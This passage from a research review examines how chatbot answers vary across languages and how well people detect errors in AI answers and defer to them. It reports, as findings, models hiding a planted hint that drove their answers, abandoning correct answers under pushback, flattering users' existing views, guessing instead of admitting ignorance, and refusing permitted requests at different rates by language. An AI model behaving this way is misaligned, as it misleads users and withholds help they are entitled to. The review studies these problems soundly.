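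Consistent answers can also be unsafe. *HerHealthEval* (2026) tested a model on women's health cases before and after extra training in English, French and Arabic. After the training, the model looked far more consistent in French and Arabic because it called nearly every case routine. In each of those two languages, it missed about 173 of the 174 cases that needed a doctor. Its overall accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points because most cases didn't need a doctor.

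Some differences between answers in different languages are appropriate. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out that American and German-speaking doctors use different tools to decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, so an answer in German that follows German guidelines isn't an error. But language is a poor guide to where someone lives, since a question in Spanish may come from Madrid, Buenos Aires or rural Mexico. In their survey of 348 professionals, anthropologists favoured adapting answers to the culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. They found no research on whether adapting answers serves patients better.

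Other differences are harder to defend. Bui and colleagues cite Xu and Hu, who found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers and underestimated the severity of depression when prompted in Chinese, compared with English.

### Refusals that cancel out in the average

Suppose one chatbot refuses 30% of requests in Hindi and 10% in French, and another does the reverse. Averaged over both chatbots, the refusal rate is 20% in each language. But someone who uses only the first chatbot, in Hindi, is refused three times as often as someone who uses it in French.

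In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) found this kind of cancellation. They wrote requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as winning a promotion that would displace a superior, and translated them into seven languages. They also included requests that involve no shift in power but are often refused by models, such as dark fiction. For each type of request, refusal rates averaged over models differed by at most 5 percentage points between the eight languages.

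Individual models varied more. Some gap between a model's most and least refused languages will arise by chance, so the researchers shuffled the language labels to estimate its size. The real gaps, measured as ratios of the odds of refusal, were about 1.5 to 2 times as large as the shuffled ones. Each model tended to refuse more often in the same languages across different types of request, but the ranking of languages by refusal rate barely agreed between models.

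Averages also depend on how many people use each model. When Martorell and colleagues weighted the models by their traffic on one platform, the odds of refusing a request to take power from someone else were 31% higher in Hindi than in English. If models refused a request 24% of the time in English, they would refuse it about 29% of the time in Hindi. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers excluded one popular model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

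The experiment also varied the nationalities of the user and the person who would lose power. When one was on the American side and the other on the Chinese side, swapping their countries changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 points. But models refused more when either person came from China or an allied country, and the swap can hide this because the two effects work against each other.

### Probabilities that change with the language

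People also ask chatbots how likely something is, such as whether a business will succeed. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models for the chance of success in 60 invented scenarios and, separately, for the chance of failure. The two should add up to 100, so their score is equivalent to:

score = estimated chance of success + estimated chance of failure − 100

A positive score means that a model overstates the combined chances of success and failure. Cho and Koshiyama call such a score optimistic, but the formula doesn't support that, because a model scores +20 whether it puts success at 80 and failure at 40 or success at 40 and failure at 80.

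Across 17 models, the average score was between +6.5 and +8.1 in all six languages tested. Scores typically varied by 1.5 points between languages for the same model, but by 7.2 points between models. The model mattered much more than the language for these estimates, unlike for the political topics in *Clash of Languages*.

A few models were exceptions. Mistral Small's score rose from +9.6 in English to +20.1 in Chinese, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from +13.1 to +7.2. If Mistral's extra 10.5 points were split evenly between the two questions, someone asking in Chinese about either the risk of failure or the chance of success would get an estimate about 5 points higher than someone asking the same question in English.

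### Which cause explains which gap?

The evidence for weaker ability is strongest for small models in languages such as Hausa and Swahili. These models answer the same questions well in English, and larger models answer them well in both languages. Refusals alone can't explain the Hausa results, because many of the small models' answers were wrong or unintelligible.

Claude 3 Opus must have done worse for the less educated Iranian because it reacted to the description of the user, whether by adjusting to that user or by playing a part. Weaker ability in a language can't explain the result, since every question was in English and Claude answered most of them correctly when it had no description. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) gives further evidence that identity and language have separate effects. Models gave less practical support for changing behaviour when a prompt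 merely stated the user's language background than when they worked in that language. An English prompt about a Persian speaker therefore can't substitute for a question in Persian.

Safety training is the most plausible reason for refusals on subjects such as explosives and drugs, but the evidence is indirect. Claude gave some users information that it withheld from Alexei, so it could have answered him, and the description of him seems to have triggered the refusal. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback may discourage models from answering people they might mislead, but they didn't test this. *PowerBench* also counts a reply as a refusal if it fails to engage with the request, so some refusals in languages such as Swahili may come from poor comprehension. Researchers could test the role of safety training by comparing the same model before and after it. Bladon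 and Bent made a similar comparison to study how post-training affects models' preferences between countries.

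## Can people spot a bad answer in a field or language they do not know?

People who lack the relevant knowledge usually miss the errors that researchers plant in answers. Translation is a clear test of this, because researchers can compare readers who know the original language with readers who don't.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested this at Planet Word, a museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they read a short Spanish message with an English translation and said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two photographs showed the place she meant, rated their confidence, and learned whether they had chosen correctly.

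The translations in the first and last rounds were correct, and those in the middle two contained errors. Some visitors got clumsy wording, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one, and others got a change of meaning, but neither kind of error affected the choice of photograph. A third group got a change of meaning that pointed to the wrong photograph. In one message, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages on the floor near a lift. The translation had "write" instead of "stepped on", which fitted a photograph of sticky notes about favourite foreign words.

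The 452 visitors in the analysis rated their own Spanish. Those who knew it well noticed all three types of error. Those who knew some noticed the clumsy wording but not the two types of error that changed the meaning. Those who knew none didn't reliably notice any of the errors, even clumsy wording that English speakers could detect without seeing the Spanish. When the translation pointed to the wrong photograph, visitors with little or no Spanish chose correctly less often than usual, while fluent speakers did about as well as usual.

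The results are most reliable for the 353 visitors who knew some Spanish. Only 63 knew none and 36 knew it well, or roughly 21 and 12 people for each type of error. With groups this small, the visitors who knew no Spanish may have noticed some errors without producing a statistically significant difference. Misleading translations may also have hurt the fluent speakers slightly.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that many visitors relied on the translations because they could not assess them, not because they believed them. Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices, but the type of error had no significant effect on confidence, so their doubts didn't help them tell which translations were wrong. Visitors who got misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but with little success.

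Some of this reliance was unavoidable, because the task required visitors to choose a photograph and gave them little else to go on. Outside the museum, they might have asked a Spanish speaker, used a tool to check the translation or put off the decision.

Readers can also notice odd wording without realising that it is a translation error. *An Investigation of Warning Erroneous Chat Translations in Cross-lingual Communication* (2024) surveyed English, Chinese and Japanese readers of chat messages and collected about 600 responses from each group. Without hints, the Japanese readers noticed mistranslations much less often than the others. Some English and Chinese participants said that warnings had helped them see that a strange expression was an error and not a joke or slang.

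### Translations that read well but lose content

Clumsy wording is a less useful warning now that models write fluently. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which fluency gave users a false sense that a translation was reliable. In the museum, visitors were slightly less willing to use the translator again after clumsy wording than after a change of meaning that had no consequences (2.81 against 3.00 out of 5), although the change of meaning was arguably the worse fault.

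In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice lost content when they can read the original. They told 306 English-speaking participants that a system had translated a text into Chinese and back into English. In fact, ChatGPT had paraphrased the English to make it easy to read. For a second version, a researcher restored content that the paraphrase had simplified or dropped. Participants saw the original beside one of the versions and rated the translation's overall quality from 1 to 7.

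For simple stories, raters gave the more faithful version 5.85 and the more readable one 5.27. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the ratings were almost identical, at 5.23 and 5.21, although the two versions differed a good deal. Of all the distinct content words in the original and the faithful translation combined, 45% appeared in both, compared with 14% for the readable translation.

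Word overlap is a crude measure, since a good paraphrase can replace most of the words. The faithful version also scored higher on a measure of similarity in meaning, though by a smaller margin. Participants may also have noticed that the readable version had lost content but thought the easier reading made up for it, and a single overall rating can't show whether they did. The researchers tested the two versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, so changing attitudes to AI could have affected the comparison. They also used only two texts of each kind.

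Even so, readers shown the original may not judge how much of it a translation keeps. These participants could read the original, unlike most people who need a translation.

### What models know and what people think they know

In subjects other than languages, people often have to judge an answer by its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people in the US to read models' answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants saw either exam questions in subjects such as physics and history, answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, or trivia questions, answered by a version of GPT-4o. Few participants had specialist knowledge of the exam subjects.

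The researchers measured two things. The first is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. They sorted answers into groups by how confident people were and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group is 0.3. For GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations, the overall error was about 0.29, mostly because people were too confident.

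The other measure is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, based on the probabilities they gave their own answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities, and the models' explanations conveyed little of the information in them about which answers were doubtful.

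Longer explanations made people more confident in answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In a second set of experiments, some answers came with explanations of about 100 words, and others with only a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted the answers with long explanations more, but their score for telling right from wrong was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without any explanation, which is no real difference. A user who asks for more detail to judge an answer may just become more convinced by it.

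Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject more highly were no better at judging the answers. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Wording that matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer, improved calibration and discrimination but did not improve participants' own answers.

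The calibration result depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Anyone who expected a chatbot to do better than that would look overconfident. The choice of questions matters less for the discrimination result, which depends on how people ranked the answers and not on their average confidence. The models are old, and newer ones probably get more of these questions right, but that alone wouldn't make their remaining errors easier to spot.

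People can also be confident in wrong judgements after seeing evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judged whether claims were true using retrieved text, a model's explanation or both. Their average confidence in their wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The time they took was only weakly correlated with their accuracy (0.1).

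Users' own reports are a poor guide to how many errors they miss. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of respondents said they had encountered hallucinations (statements that a model makes up), and 14% weren't sure. Among those who had encountered them, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. Someone who relies on that sign won't report errors that are well written.

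### Medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people without medical training can judge medical answers. They had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged 56% of GPT-3's answers to be highly accurate. In one experiment, 96 people rated some of the answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them.

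| Answer written by | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.97 |
| GPT-3, higher accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, lower accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 4.48 |

Readers rated the less accurate GPT-3 answers a little below the more accurate ones, so they may have had some sense of the difference. But they rated the less accurate answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow the advice. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

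One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drain between the ribs. GPT-3's reply was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A reader who saw only that reply might find it suitably cautious, without learning that doctors treat the problem differently.

The experiment may exaggerate how badly people judge medical content. Some of the doctors' answers were hurried and full of typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand, so they may have preferred GPT-3 for its clearer writing. The physicians who judged GPT-3's accuracy also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "lower accuracy"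 labels may therefore reflect prejudice against AI.

A model's explanation may also leave out what led it to an answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a hint to 100 medical exam questions, stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, but ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, so someone who read only their explanations would rarely have learned that a hint had influenced the answer.

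### How much subject knowledge helps

Beginners can miss errors even when they have the means to check. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants had an online textbook and a search engine, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems with the chatbot's answers. According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from Li's university, participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

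Some participants checked an answer only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This is a sensible shortcut for an expert, but a beginner may know too little to notice a conflict. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors, while non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience reported fewer. Some people may have noticed errors without reporting them, but the low scores on the practice problems suggest that many believed what the chatbot told them.

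Students who were taking or had taken a relevant course did much better in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, by Deutsch and Oca (2026). The researchers showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1 to problems in mechanics and electromagnetism, two right and two wrong. The students accepted the wrong solutions only 7.9% of the time. But they rejected the correct ones 21.1% of the time, so some of their success may have come from a general tendency to reject solutions rather than from spotting errors.

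These two results don't show exactly how much knowledge helps, because the tasks were different. The engineering students had to decide whether each solution was right, while the statistics learners were trying to learn and had to notice errors unprompted. Being asked to look for errors probably helps, whatever a person knows. The engineering study also included only two wrong solutions, and students who were more frequent users of AI made more mistakes.

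*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when its answer was wrong but more accurate when it was right. Telling users to trust chatbots less could therefore lead them to reject more good answers as well as more bad ones, without making them better at telling the two apart.

Even experts miss errors if nobody tells them what to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers evaluated a model's answers to scholarly questions. Before they received a list of error types, only one to three of them mentioned any particular kind of hallucination. One expert noticed a false citation only because it got the expert's own name wrong. With the list, five experts found false citation details. Their expertise was the same both times, so much of the improvement probably came from knowing what to check.

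Citations can also lead experts to abandon a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer and its sources. The model raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

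However, physicians kept their correct answer less often when they thought that at least one citation supported the model's answer. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 cases in which no citation seemed to support the model's answer. The numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The physicians judged the citations after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to think that the sources supported it.

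People defer to AI even on puzzles they could have checked themselves, so lack of knowledge isn't the only reason they accept wrong answers. But a person without the relevant knowledge may miss an error even when they look for it.

### Why slant is harder to spot than a factual error

All the experiments above used answers with errors or omissions that don't systematically favour one side. Readers can catch a factual error because it contradicts something, such as another sentence in the answer, a textbook or their own knowledge. A slanted answer may contradict none of these, because every sentence in it can be true.

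Checking the facts in a slanted answer can make it more convincing. In the earlier rent cap example, someone who looked up every fact in a one-sided answer would find them all correct, and might then trust the answer more.

Health answers can leave out a lot while stating little that is false. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, against criteria written by physicians. Of the accuracy points the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. A general check found no factually incorrect information in 93.4% of the overviews, though it missed some errors. Overviews whose statements had better support in their sources were no more accurate or complete. These omissions are slant only if they consistently favour one side, but a reader would find them just as hard to notice either way.

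An answer can mislead readers through emphasis even when it includes the fact they need. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a false assumption in a patient's question. In three of them, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. For example, a model may warn a patient against a dangerous diet and then explain at length how to monitor progress on it. This answer would pass a checklist that covers only whether the warning is present, but the patient may remember mainly the instructions.

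Users can check whether a formula is right in a statistics textbook, but even careful judges disagree about what counts as slanted. Users who suspect slant may therefore be unable to confirm it, and they may not notice slant that matches their own views.

In one experiment, 54% of participants detected a partisan slant in a model's answers. Readers who follow a political debate often know what the other side would say, so they can compare an answer with that. Someone who asks about a land dispute in a country they have never visited may not know that there is another side.

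## Why do people accept answers they have not checked?

People accept unchecked answers partly to save effort. It can also be sensible, because anyone who never accepted them would learn very little from other people, books or machines.

### Wrong answers to puzzles people could check

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, using seven Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Anyone who can add can check a proposed answer, even if they wouldn't have found the right one alone.

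In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, while 238 had an optional GPT-4o chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Correct answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by about 14, although the paper's summary gives the drop as 15.

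People opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer unaided. The overall drop in accuracy, 14.3 points, is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles for which people opened the chat, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. By that estimate, about a quarter of the chatbot's wrong answers led people to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right.

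Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest. But the experiments recorded people's answers and not how they reached them, so someone who worked through the puzzle, read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

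In the experiments, people failed to check answers that they could have checked. But someone who can't read Georgian and asks about a court case reported only in that language can't find a mistake by thinking harder. These experiments can't show whether that person would defer more than the puzzle solvers did or be more cautious because they know they are ignorant.

### Confidence, trust and time pressure

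The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those who worked alone. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but people who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Even so, an extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

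People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average person and someone who trusts AI more than five in six people do) had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test had odds about three quarters lower. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often, but when they did open it, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong answers. Shaw and Nave didn't assign these traits, so other differences between people may explain part of the pattern.

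Time pressure hurt people's own reasoning more than it changed their reliance on the chatbot. In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they solved 32.6% of puzzles, compared with 46.9% for people who had no deadline. But they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often (72.3% with a deadline, 74.6% without). People with a deadline who opened the chat at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when the chatbot was correct, much better than hurried people did without it, and 12.1% right when it was wrong.

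The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if accuracy mattered to them. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers (57.7%), though fewer than the other participants did (80.0%). They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

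Shaw and Nave always combined the money with the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. This matters outside the laboratory because a patient asking about a medicine has a far stronger reason to care than 20 cents, but doesn't find out a few seconds later whether the answer was right.

### Why detail and a calm tone persuade

The form of an answer also affects whether people accept it. Wu and colleagues asked 304 people in the US to judge 24 claims each, half factual and half matters of opinion. Participants rated each claim on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100, read an AI's response, and then rated the claim again. Short responses contained one fact and one source, while detailed ones contained at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. The tone was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

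Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hesitant responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Detail added about 3.7 points in the researchers' statistical model. Detailed responses and neutral ones also made people more likely to change sides. Emphatic responses did not reliably do so, although participants felt about equally influenced by emphatic and neutral responses. The most persuasive responses were therefore detailed and neutral in tone, and the researchers noticed that the model used this tone by default.

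The AI was always right about the factual claims, and the share of them that people judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that detail makes people believe false statements. But recognising the truth doesn't fully explain why people moved towards the AI, because they also did so on matters of opinion, where it argued for either side. They moved 10.9 points on opinions, compared with 15.4 on facts.

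In 19.3% of cases, though, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. The researchers measured only immediate changes.

Detail is a fairly good sign that a person knows the subject. A witness who gives names and dates has usually been there, and a colleague who cites a report expects that someone may read it. But a language model can produce a page of detail as easily as a sentence, whether or not the facts are right, so the habit of trusting detailed accounts may mislead people when they use chatbots. Steyvers and colleagues found in their experiments that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

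### How often people open the sources

Sources would be a better reason to trust an answer if people read them. About half of those who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the original story, but browsing records suggest a much lower rate, at least for search engines. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). They clicked on a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had one.

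The two figures measure different things: the share of people who say they often click, and the share of visits in which somebody did. Many answers, such as the height of a mountain, are also too trivial to check. But if people open so few links, citations must mostly persuade people who haven't read the sources.

Some of this trust may be reasonable. A reader might assume that someone else would catch a false citation, as might happen in a newspaper with thousands of readers. That assumption is weaker for a chatbot, which writes each answer for one person, so probably nobody will open the source if that person doesn't.

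### How reliable must a chatbot be?

Whether it is reasonable to use an unchecked answer depends on how often the chatbot is right and on how well the user would do alone. Shaw and Nave's results allow a rough calculation. If the chatbot is right with probability p, having it available raises accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong. It helps on average if

25 × p > 15 × (1 − p), which means p > 15 / (25 + 15) = 37.5%

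A chatbot that was wrong three times in five would still have improved the average participant's score. This estimate includes puzzles for which participants never opened the chat. Counting only the puzzles for which they did gives a similar threshold, about 37% accuracy, because they opened it almost equally often whether it was right or wrong.

The threshold isn't a fixed property of chatbots. The same calculation with the unrounded scores gives different thresholds for different groups.

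| Participants | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Pay and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers, but the chatbot had to be more reliable to be worth having. These people solved many more puzzles by themselves, so they had less to gain from a right answer and more to lose from a wrong one. (In the third experiment, each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the last two thresholds are imprecise.)

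Deferring to a chatbot looks most reasonable for people who can't check its answers. If someone knows nothing about a subject, their own guess would almost certainly be wrong, so a wrong answer from the chatbot hardly lowers their score, and the threshold for deferring falls towards zero.

That conclusion depends on treating a wrong belief as no worse than having no answer. In the puzzles, a blank and a mistake both scored zero, but a person who doesn't know whether two medicines are safe together can ask a pharmacist. Suppose, compared with waiting to find out, acting on a wrong answer does three times as much harm as acting on a right answer does good. Acting on the chatbot's answers is then better than waiting only if the chatbot is right more than 75% of the time.

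To do the calculation, the user also needs a value of p for the subject in question. A chatbot might correctly answer 90% of questions on European history but only 20% of those on one disputed border. Its answers about the border would then fall below all the thresholds above, even though its average accuracy exceeds them. A user who knew that the chatbot was weak on the border would know to look elsewhere, but someone new to the subject has no way of telling.

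The calculation also doesn't measure bias, because it counts errors without regard to their direction. A chatbot that correctly answers 70% of questions about a country's politics has the same p whether its mistakes are random or all favor one party. If an answer is slanted but contains only true statements, the slant doesn't affect p.

### How can a novice choose an expert?

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice lacks the expertise to judge their claims directly. Goldman described five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

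A novice who cannot follow an argument may still see that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman warned that a skilled debater can seem to answer every objection through polish alone. Chatbots answer every objection quickly and smoothly, so a user can learn little from their manner about whether the answers are correct.

Objecting to a chatbot's answer doesn't help much either, because the model may drop a correct answer. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers about climate change. All 15 gave up a significant share of these answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth also tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about three false claims, and only one of the three models gave way. So a user whose objection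 leads to a retraction has learned little about whether the original answer was correct.

Agreement from other experts is evidence for a claim only if they would have disagreed had the claim been false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. Chatbots from rival companies share enough errors that a second chatbot's agreement is much weaker evidence than a second independent expert's, even though the chatbots don't follow one another. An encyclopedia or a doctor would usually be a better second opinion, if the user can reach one and understand the answer.

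The nearest thing to an examiner's assessment of a chatbot is a published test. One such test, from the firm Artificial Analysis, bears directly on trust because it measures how often models guess when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The guessing rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

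The rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. A model can guess often and still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly.

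A guessing rate of 59% means that a model answers 59% of the questions it doesn't know, so the share of its answers that are wrong can be much lower. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One guesses on 59% of the other 40, which adds about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. The other guesses on 4%, which adds fewer than two, so about 3% of its answers are wrong. It is far more reasonable to accept an unchecked answer from the second model, even though both know the same amount.

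A novice can apply this test by looking up these rates before choosing a chatbot. But the rates are averages over many subjects, so they don't show whether a particular answer is a guess. They also measure errors on questions with settled answers, and a model that declines every question it can't answer could still lean to one side on a contested matter.

Goldman's fourth kind of evidence is a reason to suspect bias, as when a company pays a scientist to test its product. Users can find out who owns a chatbot, and they might reasonably be wary of what a Chinese model says about the Chinese government. But much of the slant in chatbots' answers doesn't follow the owner's interests, so a user who looks only at the owner would miss it. For example, American models give more favourable answers about China's government when the question is in Chinese, and a search tool can repeat claims from a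 partisan website that its developer has never heard of.

Goldman thought track records might give the novice the best evidence, because some expert claims become easy to check later. A novice can't verify an astronomer's calculation that an eclipse will occur on a certain date, but on that date anyone can see whether it happens. The feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment gave people this kind of track record, which may be one reason they followed fewer wrong answers.

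Chatbot users can collect such evidence for some kinds of question, because they can see whether a recipe or a spreadsheet formula works. But a good record with spreadsheets is weak evidence of how the same chatbot describes a foreign land dispute. Users may never see a one-sided account of that dispute proved wrong, so they could ask about such subjects for years without gathering a track record.

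One partial substitute for checking an answer is to ask about a related subject that the user knows. A Kenyan who wants to learn about politics in Peru could first ask about politics in Kenya and see how fair the answer is. But the results for languages and countries show that slant varies a great deal between topics, so a fair answer about Kenya is only weak evidence that an answer about Peru will be fair.

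### When people reject the answer

People don't defer to AI on everything. Researchers in Michigan reported in 2026 that people discounted an AI that disagreed with them. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, from the French business school IÉSEG, describes experiments with a similar result. When events matched people's expectations, they tended to dismiss an AI that contradicted them, often assuming it was malfunctioning. But when events surprised them, they stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own.

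Political and moral beliefs also affect which answers people accept. Liu and Moore, at the University of Edinburgh, told people an expert AI system's verdicts on contentious moral issues. People were more willing to act on a verdict when it agreed with what they already believed. This tendency protects them against some slanted answers, but it also makes them reject fair answers they dislike and accept slanted ones they like.

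People don't always resist when someone disagrees with them, though. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who argued against their view. A language model wrote all the partner's replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

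Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many thought that its opinions were fixed or that it had none. The UNESCO results suggest they were mistaken, since the models often gave way at once. Tomaino's studies assigned people at random to a supposed human or AI partner, so they are good evidence that believing the partner was an AI affected persuasion. They are weaker evidence that arguing less was the reason, because they didn't control how much anyone argued.

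The strength of people's existing views may partly explain why these results differ. Few people care deeply about when others exercise, whereas the participants in the IÉSEG experiments had just seen events confirm what they expected. Wu and colleagues also found that beliefs moved less when people had felt sure at the start. If firm views do make people harder to sway, someone who asks about an unfamiliar country has little protection, because they have no firm view for the answer to contradict.

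Chatbots may seldom challenge people who already have a view. A study reported in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* found that chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm a user's existing point of view when asked for advice. Participants who received affirming advice about their relationships became more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise.

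## Do slanted answers change what people believe?

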